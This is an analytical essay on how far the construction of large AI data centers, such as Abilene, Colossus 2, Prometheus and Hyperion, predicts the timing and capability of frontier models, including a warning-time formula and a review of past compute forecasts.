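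This uncertainty affects any forecast based on OpenAI's expected threshold. If loss kept falling at the 2026 rate, the company would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate, it would take almost a year and a half. The choice of rate affects the forecast far more than the exact size of OpenAI's next cluster does.

### How fast methods improve

Improvements in methods and data can have the same effect as a larger cluster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the amount of compute it saves. If an old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain level of capability and a new one needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the new method is five times as efficient. Using the new method with the original 10^26 FLOP would produce a more capable model.

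Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. At that rate, a developer could match the result of a 10^26 FLOP run a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

The capacity of record-setting sites has been doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew at that pace and methods improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about 20-fold a year. Better methods would account for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Under Epoch AI's lower assumption of threefold progress, they would account for slightly less than half.

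These shares are only illustrative, because developers don't always use the whole of the largest site, but they show why a cluster's opening date is an incomplete guide to a model's capability. Over the median lag of about 243 days, methods would improve 2.1-fold to 3.3-fold under the two assumptions. A developer that started over then could get a noticeably better model from the same chips.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability may fall 60-fold a year. A critic replied that this estimate partly reflects the choice of starting points. Grok 3 and Meta's Llama models probably used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so later models could match them with much less. Progress would look slower if measured from GPT,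 Claude or Gemini models. If the critic is right, a large cluster can help a company catch up with better researchers elsewhere, but at a high cost.

Compute and methods are also hard to separate because some methods work better at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. At about 10^15 FLOP, using the Transformer instead of the LSTM was worth about a sixfold increase in compute. At 10^17 FLOP it was worth a 28-fold increase, and extrapolation gives about 91-fold at the scale researchers used when they introduced the Transformer in 2017.

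An estimate of algorithmic progress would attribute that 91-fold gain to the new design, although most of the gain depended on having enough compute to use the design. This weakens the argument that larger clusters don't yield more capable models, because a company may need larger training runs to benefit from its own discoveries, even if later developers can repeat the result with less compute.

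### From experiments to better methods

Kaplan says compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This is compatible with his claim about training runs, because a developer can use a million chips to find a method that makes a cheap run possible.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most AI research as incremental work in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The pace then depends on how many experiments they can run at once and how quickly they get results. A larger cluster helps with both, even if the company never uses it for a single large run.

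AI models can now do some of the work of making training faster. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The test is a small and well-defined problem, so these results don't imply similar speedups on a frontier run, where engineers have already removed the obvious waste.

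More research labour may eventually be of little use without more chips to test the ideas it produces. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and a shortage of compute had not stopped it. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute is a bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow research later. If he is right, additional clusters would become more valuable as AI takes over more research.

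This indirect route has no fixed delay. An experiment may succeed in a week or fail for two years. Researchers can apply a successful method to a model in post-training, but they usually can't use a new pretraining method until they train the next base model. They can also move a method to a different cluster, and a forecaster then cannot connect the released model with the site that made it possible.

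Suppose a new cluster lets a company make its methods four times as efficient each year instead of three. After eight months, the methods would be only about 21% more efficient than they would have been without the cluster, and after two years about 78% more efficient. The cluster's effect would be large, but it would build up gradually across releases and not appear in any single one.

According to Brockman, research behind Spud accumulated over two years before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5 and scored 4.7 points higher on Anthropic's index, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Most of the gain in score probably came from post-training.

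### Jumps without new clusters

The largest acceleration in the public ECI began too early for the new giant clusters to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew 90% faster from April 2024 than it had before. Growth in METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. Grok 3, the first model known to come from a cluster of 100,000 H100s, didn't appear until February 2025.

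Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. But the estimated date of a break in a noisy series can easily be wrong by several months. Both dates are too early for a model trained on a 100,000-chip cluster.

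In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum page begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the acceleration was specific to OpenAI, not industry-wide. OpenAI's trend became about twice as steep in 2024, which made the frontier's trend steeper too. Anthropic's trend changed by a similar amount only in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

Anthropic's change came several months after New Carlisle opened, so hardware could have contributed. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and Anthropic may have needed the extra chips. But no Claude model is confirmed to have been trained at New Carlisle, and OpenAI's earlier change came without a comparable site, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the campus caused Anthropic's change.

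The acceleration may also partly reflect how people measure AI progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on capability scales, points out that the choice of benchmarks depends on what current models can do. The ECI and METR's measure could therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

### Large clusters with different results

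xAI's record shows that a larger cluster can help. Grok 2 scores 130.4 on the public ECI, and Grok 3, for which Musk claimed ten times as much pretraining compute, scores 138.7. Grok 4 scores 147.4, so reinforcement learning on the enlarged cluster added about as many points as the much larger pretraining run had. Better methods must explain some of both gains. Still, xAI had little time to develop them, and it is hard to see how it could have improved so quickly without Colossus 1.

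The gains didn't put xAI ahead immediately. OpenAI's o1 came out two months before Grok 3 and scores 142.3. Its base model had almost the same loss as GPT-4.

Meta is the clearest case of a company with a very large cluster but not the most capable model. In Epoch AI's table, its Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores 127.7, which is 4.6 points below the best earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.3. By April 2025 Meta had a cluster of 129,000 H100s, and Maverick, the better of its two Llama 4 releases, scored 132.7. The best score by then was o1's 142.3, so Meta's gap to the frontier had roughly doubled, to 9.6 points.

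The margins of error are wide, especially for the Llama models, but measurement error is unlikely to explain Maverick's low score. Maverick scored about the same as a Google model from almost a year earlier. Twelve days before Maverick's release, DeepSeek, a Chinese company not known to have had a cluster of that size, released a version of its V3 model that scores 136.5.

Meta's results don't disprove the relationship between compute and loss. Meta never released Behemoth, and even its pretraining used only part of the cluster, so the public never saw what the whole cluster could produce. But outsiders who saw the hardware and expected a leading model would still have been wrong.

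Meta released Muse Spark when its Prometheus site was about four times the original size of Colossus 1, but Muse Spark did not become the leading model. Meta's overhaul of its research program may have mattered more for its next model than any further growth in the cluster.

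## How much warning buildout evidence gives a forecaster

A large cluster is only a loose guide to how capable the next model will be, but it takes so long to build that a forecaster can often see a possible training run years ahead. The warning time is:

warning time = visible construction time − delay in noticing + cluster-to-release lag

Visible construction time runs from the first work on the ground to the day a stated amount of capacity comes online. The delay in noticing is the part of that time before the forecaster knows the site will hold a large AI cluster. The lag then adds a median of about eight months of warning. Confirmed lags fall between 168 and 363 days, and one unfinished case has already reached 413 days.

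### How long construction takes

Epoch AI starts its count at the first land clearing or construction it can verify from satellite images or local permits. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range from construction to operation as just over a year to about 3.6 years. The time depends heavily on the site and the milestone. Gigawatts in the table measure total facility power, which is 20% to 50% higher than IT power.

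| Site | First visible work | First operation | Time taken | One gigawatt | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 8 months | By mid-June 2026 | 15–16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 16 months | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 16 months | About 1 November 2026 | 29 months |
| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 14 October 2025 | 42 months | Uncertain | Uncertain |
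| Hyperion | 20 December 2024 | 31 December 2028 (forecast) | 48 months | 31 December 2028 (forecast) | 48 months |

Most of these dates come from Epoch AI. The February date for Colossus 2 is Epoch's first entry for the site, so work may have begun a little earlier or later. The date for New Carlisle reaching a gigawatt comes from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an analysis by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects.

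The figure for Prometheus is a misleading measure of warning. Meta began clearing land there seven months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when observers could not have known that the buildings would hold one of the largest AI clusters in the world. Meta may not have known either. Hyperion, Meta's next large site, is slow because its power plants are not nearly finished, although several of its buildings are.

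### The seven-month doubling

Epoch AI found that the industry's record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. It estimated this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of ten record-setting capacities. When it randomly varied the capacities and dates to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times of about ten and five months.

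Power has grown more slowly than computing. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power doubles every ten months. Together, the two rates imply that new sites get about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt as sites built a year earlier, so a forecaster who tracks only megawatts will underestimate the growth in computing.

The trend has held since Epoch AI published it in June. The fitted line, extended to early December 2026, gives about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI now lists Colossus 2 at 1.475 million. The closeness of the match is partly luck, given the error in each estimate.

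The next two years look less regular. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected two sites to bring the record back to the trend after that, QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and Hyperion in January 2028. It has since moved Hyperion to the end of 2028. Cedar Rapids also seems to be behind. Its first phase, with 990,000 H100-equivalents, was due on 15 November 2026, but the site is not among the five largest on Epoch AI's latest list, where the fifth has 769,000. Either the phase has slipped or Epoch AI has cut its estimate. No user is listed for Cedar Rapids in the June table, so a forecaster will not know whose model to expect even if the site opens on time.

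### Abilene, from cleared land to a released model

OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene, so the full warning time can be calculated for that site. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024 and the first working building to 26 September 2025, 483 days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 another 209 days after that. A forecaster who recognised the site on the first day of clearing would have had 692 days of warning, or almost 23 months, while one who knew only the opening date would have had 209 days.

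Nobody could have got the full 692 days from photographs, because an image from May 2024 would have shown only a cleared field in Texas. Stronger evidence arrived in steps:

| Evidence | Date | Warning before GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | 31 May 2024 | 692 days |
| Crusoe applies for a permit for a 360-megawatt power plant | About August 2024 | 600–630 days |
| OpenAI announces Stargate | January 2025 | 447–477 days |
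| Oracle starts delivering chips | June 2025 | 297–326 days |
| First building online | 26 September 2025 | 209 days |
| Epoch AI launches its public catalogue of sites | November 2025 | 144–173 days |

The date of the permit application is uncertain. Cleanview's analysis puts it five months before the Stargate announcement, while a separate Cleanview timeline puts it in January 2025. A careful reader could have inferred from a power plant of that size that someone was planning an unusually large data center, but not that OpenAI would use it.

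Someone who first connected the site with OpenAI in January 2025 had already lost between 215 and 245 days of warning. The formula then gives between 447 and 477 days (483 − 215 + 209 = 477 at most), which is still more than twice the warning from the opening date alone. A forecaster who waited for Epoch AI's catalogue would have started counting after the building opened, and so would have had less warning than the lag. The catalogue now lists new sites during construction, so this problem should be smaller for later clusters.

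GPT-6 Astra, a larger model than GPT-5.5, also came from Abilene. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built it with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Abilene was the only Stargate site in Texas with chips running. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the Astra run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs.

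Epoch AI estimates that two buildings at Abilene hold about 100,000 GPUs. The second opened on 24 December 2025, and OpenAI announced Astra 253 days after that, on 3 September 2026, which was 825 days after the land clearing. Only selected organizations had access at first, so the lag to general release was slightly longer. The third and fourth buildings opened at most 103 days before the announcement, too late to have supported the whole run. Astra does not change the record of lags, which counts only the first frontier model from each cluster, but it gives a forecaster a useful second case. It used most of the early capacity and arrived more than four months after the cluster's first frontier model.

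Company statements are less ambiguous than photographs, but they come late. LifeArchitect's page *GPT-6* interprets Altman's March 2026 remark about training at Abilene as referring to GPT-6, but the timing suggests GPT-5.5. The remark gave about six weeks' warning if it referred to GPT-5.5 and almost six months' if it referred to GPT-6, and listeners couldn't tell which model he meant.

### A forecast for Hyperion

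Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is a suitable case for a forecast because Epoch AI has watched it since land clearing and no model has come from it. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, projects 2.84 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028 and 5.24 million a year later. The 2028 figure depends on two gas plants, totaling 1,508 megawatts, that the local utility expects to finish by then. Another plant should follow in 2029.

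Meta's plans are consistent with Epoch AI's projection that Hyperion will have 2.06 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2029. Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center* reports that Meta said in July 2025 it aimed to have two gigawatts online there by 2030. The Next Web reports that Meta eventually wants five gigawatts for computing at the site, with ten gas plants instead of the three it first planned.

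A forecaster who looked only at the buildings would expect a model far too soon. The first two buildings had complete roofs by 19 April 2026. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from then, which would put them in operation by 16 September. Here it instead follows its rule of waiting for evidence of power, which makes its estimate more than two years later.

The release window depends on two uncertain quantities. For the opening date, Epoch AI's usual margin for less closely studied sites is six months either way, which is optimistic here because future dates are less certain than past ones. For the lag, a reasonable central estimate is nine and a half months, with about four months either way to cover the range from Grok 3 to the current wait for Grok 5. If the two errors are independent, they combine as follows:

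combined error = √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2 months

Adding nine and a half months to the end of 2028 gives a central date of mid-October 2029, and the combined error gives a window from early March 2029 to late May 2030. The central date gives nearly five years of warning from land clearing and about two years and ten months from today.

The true date is more likely to fall after this window than before it. Epoch AI moved its timeline for Hyperion back by a year between June and November 2026, and another one-year delay would move the window to between March 2030 and May 2031. The date could also fall before the window. If Meta spreads the 2028 capacity evenly over nine buildings, each will hold about 315,000 H100-equivalents, more than the two Abilene buildings that could have trained Astra. If Meta finds temporary power for one building in 2027, it could train a large model there before the main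 plants are ready.

The size of the run is harder to predict than the date. The estimates below assume, as before, a 90-day run, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization.

| Share of the 2.84 million H100-equivalents | Basis for the share | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Share of OpenAI's 2024 research computing that went to final training runs | 9 × 10^26 |
| 25% | Roughly the share of Prometheus that Muse Wonder seems to have used | 2.2 × 10^27 |
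| 100% | The whole site | 8.8 × 10^27 |

Training in 8-bit could double each figure. The smallest run in the table would be about two and a half times the size of Grok 3's, and the largest about 25 times.

A forecaster can infer from this evidence that Meta will probably be able to do a much larger training run in 2029 than any it could do at Prometheus, and that the larger run would produce a better base model if the methods were the same. The forecaster can't tell from the site whether Meta will lead its competitors or what its model will be able to do. If methods keep improving between threefold and sixfold a year, a given amount of compute in October 2029 will be equivalent to 23 to 170 times that amount today. Even a 23-fold gain is larger than the tenfold difference between using a tenth of Hyperion and using all of it.

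### Late, cancelled and reassigned sites

Forecasts based on construction produce false alarms when a site is late or ends up with a different user. Both Hyperion and Prometheus have slipped. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach about a million H100-equivalents on 1 October. Epoch AI's October page projects 989,000 in July 2027 and more than a million only in July 2028. Meta still released Muse Wonder in October, because the model didn't need the missing capacity. A late final phase delays a model only if the developer planned to train on the whole site.

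The third and fourth buildings at Abilene were also late. Crusoe started them in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. Epoch AI estimates that they opened on 23 May 2026, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, says they still weren't online in June. Cleanview also repeats a report by The Information that power and cooling problems took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. Photographs of the finished buildings would not reveal these outages.

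OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports. Construction continued, so satellite images did not show that the future cluster had changed hands. A forecaster who counted the expansion toward OpenAI's next model would have attributed real capacity to the wrong company.

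The other six American Stargate sites all had some activity by April 2026, though at Lordstown, Ohio, the land had only been cleared. Epoch AI projected that five of the six would be complete by the end of 2028. Several face obstacles that have little to do with construction speed. New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the site there in March 2026, and Cleanview thinks a dispute over federal permits could delay the project by years. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents oppose the site in Michigan. Amazon was the first of these companies to reach a gigawatt, and it used the grid at New Carlisle, even though on-site power was supposed to avoid long waits for a grid connection.

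Construction forecasts can be too early even a few months ahead. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Three of the five largest sites on the latest list have clearly reached it. The other two, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, have 676 and 636 megawatts of IT power, which implies total power of about 760 to 1,010 megawatts each. At least one of them will probably not reach a gigawatt this year.

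A forecaster who waits for stronger evidence can reduce false alarms but will have less warning. An announcement comes first and is the easiest to cancel. Land clearing shows that someone has spent money, and installed turbines show that the site will have power. By the time chips arrive, most of the construction time has passed.

### Three forecasts and their outcomes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of cluster growth in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected that the largest training cluster would grow tenfold every two years, reaching about a million H100-equivalents and one gigawatt around 2026, then ten million and ten gigawatts around 2028.

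Aschenbrenner's 2026 projection was accurate. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in June, and Epoch AI estimates that Abilene followed in November. Aschenbrenner also expected natural gas to power the largest clusters, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, cites Meta's ten gas plants for Hyperion as support. His 2028 projection looks too high for a single site. The largest site Epoch AI has projected for that year, in New Mexico, would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents and 2.2 gigawatts. But the seven American Stargate sites together are planned to exceed nine gigawatts by 2029, so linked sites could come close to his figure.

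Aschenbrenner's timing for models is harder to score. A site with a million H100-equivalents exists, but OpenAI's largest disclosed run used only about a quarter of that. He also thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. That date hasn't arrived, and company announcements won't settle the question. After Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", but Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* notes that the term, short for artificial general intelligence, has no common definition.

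A compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, projected that the world's AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. That rate implies about 19 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 20 million for that date, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar total in May 2026. The hardware forecast has been accurate so far.

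The scenario predicted the largest training runs too early. It described the leading company bringing data centers online in late 2025 that could train a model with 10^28 FLOP. Under the assumptions used for Hyperion, a 90-day run on Astra's 100,000 GPUs would use about 8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.6 × 10^27 at 8-bit precision. Even the larger figure is less than a fifth of the scenario's. The world had roughly as many chips as the compute forecast expected, but companies spread them across more sites, customers and kinds of work. The scenario's central capability forecast, that an AI will surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, is not yet due.

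Nesov made narrower predictions in June 2025. He thought the first phase of Abilene, with 100,000 chips, was already online or about to be. He expected 400,000 chips there in 2026, at a cost of $35–45 billion. He thought only Google and OpenAI were sure to have frontier-scale computing in 2026, and doubted that Meta or xAI had started building quickly enough.

The first phase came three to six months later than he expected, with one building in September and the other in December. His prediction for 2026 was right if Epoch AI is correct that the last two buildings opened around 1 November. Epoch AI puts the cost at $31.2 billion, a little below his range. He was too doubtful about xAI, whose Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents about five months before Abilene did.

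| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A cluster of a million H100-equivalents around 2026 | Colossus 2 passed this in June | Nowhere so far; capability not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | World computing growing 2.25-fold a year | About 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as forecast | Nowhere so far |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Capacity for a 10^28 FLOP model from late 2025 | OpenAI's largest disclosed run was probably about 10^27 | Model date; capability not yet due |
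| Nesov, June 2025 | 100,000 chips at Abilene by about mid-2025 | Reached in late December | Cluster date, by up to six months |
| Nesov, June 2025 | 400,000 chips at Abilene in 2026 | Reached around 1 November | Nowhere |

Forecasters have thus been better at predicting hardware than at predicting what companies do with it. A simple test of the lag shows the same problem. The three lags confirmed by autumn 2025, those of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had a median of about 243 days. Applied to the sites that opened that autumn, this median would have predicted a model from Abilene on 27 May 2026, from Prometheus on 14 June and from Colossus 2 on 19 June. Relative to these dates, GPT-5.5 came out 34 days early and Muse Wonder 120 days late, while Grok 5 is already 170 days late. If Grok 4.5 counts as the frontier model from Colossus 2, that prediction was off by only 19 days.

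### Longer lead times

Forecasters may get more warning in the future because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A large data center takes one to two years, the largest ones with their own power plants take two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four or five.

Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of computing. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they will probably fund it in stages, checking how each stage's products sell before paying for the next. A longer wait at each stage therefore means slower growth. Epoch AI's central estimate is that each tenfold increase in a lab's computing adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's computing was worth more than $15 billion at the time and was growing 2.2-fold a year,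 a rate that would make it worth a trillion dollars by about 2030. With the added delays, Epoch AI expects this to take until about 2035.

The argument applies to a lab's total compute, and the largest training runs could keep growing for a while. Epoch AI thought labs might still increase training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving final runs a larger share of the total. Final runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so OpenAI had plenty of room to increase that share.

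The main objection is that companies can build faster when they want to. xAI finished the original Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI accepts that a government effort or automated construction could shorten lead times further. Epoch AI also says the added delay could be half as long as it expects. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that build times had fallen by five months. SynMax sells such data, and its figure covers only projects that broke ground. Those projects average about 65 megawatts, so the finding doesn't contradict a claim about gigawatt sites. Hyperion's four-year wait is better evidence for Epoch AI's view, although it is only one site.

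Longer lead times would give forecasters more notice but less certainty. A company that starts a four-year project has more time to change its plans, and its assumptions about what the site is for may be outdated by the time it opens.

### What clusters add to a capability trend

A forecaster could ignore construction and extend a trend in AI capabilities. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

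This method forecasts capability directly, without matching models to clusters. But the trend can change. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in the year, put growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November. For the 34 months until the central date for Hyperion's first model, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies about a 700-fold increase in horizons, while METR's earlier estimate of seven months implies about a 30-fold increase. Over that period, the trend is at least as uncertain as a forecast based on clusters.

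The measure also needs constant updating as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the recent speedup is clearest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A forecaster can't assume the same pace for other kinds of work.

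Cluster evidence is useful mainly when it shows that hardware will grow faster or slower than before, because the trend in METR's time horizons doesn't include such a change. That trend already reflects several years in which the largest sites grew about 3.3-fold a year, so a forecaster who extends it and then adds a bonus for each new giant site counts the same hardware twice.

Epoch AI's projections contain a possible example. If the New Mexico site reaches 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and nothing larger opens, the record will have grown about 1.7-fold a year from today. Suppose that time horizons depend on effective compute, which is hardware growth multiplied by improvement in methods, and that methods improve sixfold a year. The doubling time would then lengthen in proportion to the logarithms of the two growth rates:

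3.6 months × ln(3.3 × 6) ÷ ln(1.7 × 6) ≈ 4.6 months

If methods improve threefold, the result is about 5.1 months. These figures are only illustrative, because training runs rarely use all of the largest site. A company could also build something larger by the end of 2028. If a site opening in late 2028 were built as quickly as Colossus 2, work on it might not begin until early that year, so satellite images would not show it yet.

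Clusters can also help to predict which company will make a jump. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for two years, then fell quickly in 2026. Extending the flat trend would have missed the change, but anyone following the Abilene buildout had more than a year's notice that OpenAI would soon be able to do its largest run yet. OpenAI's accumulated research, which wasn't visible in satellite images, probably contributed too. Meta's 129,000-chip cluster would have justified expecting a similar jump in 2024, but it led to Llama 4, which fell short of that.
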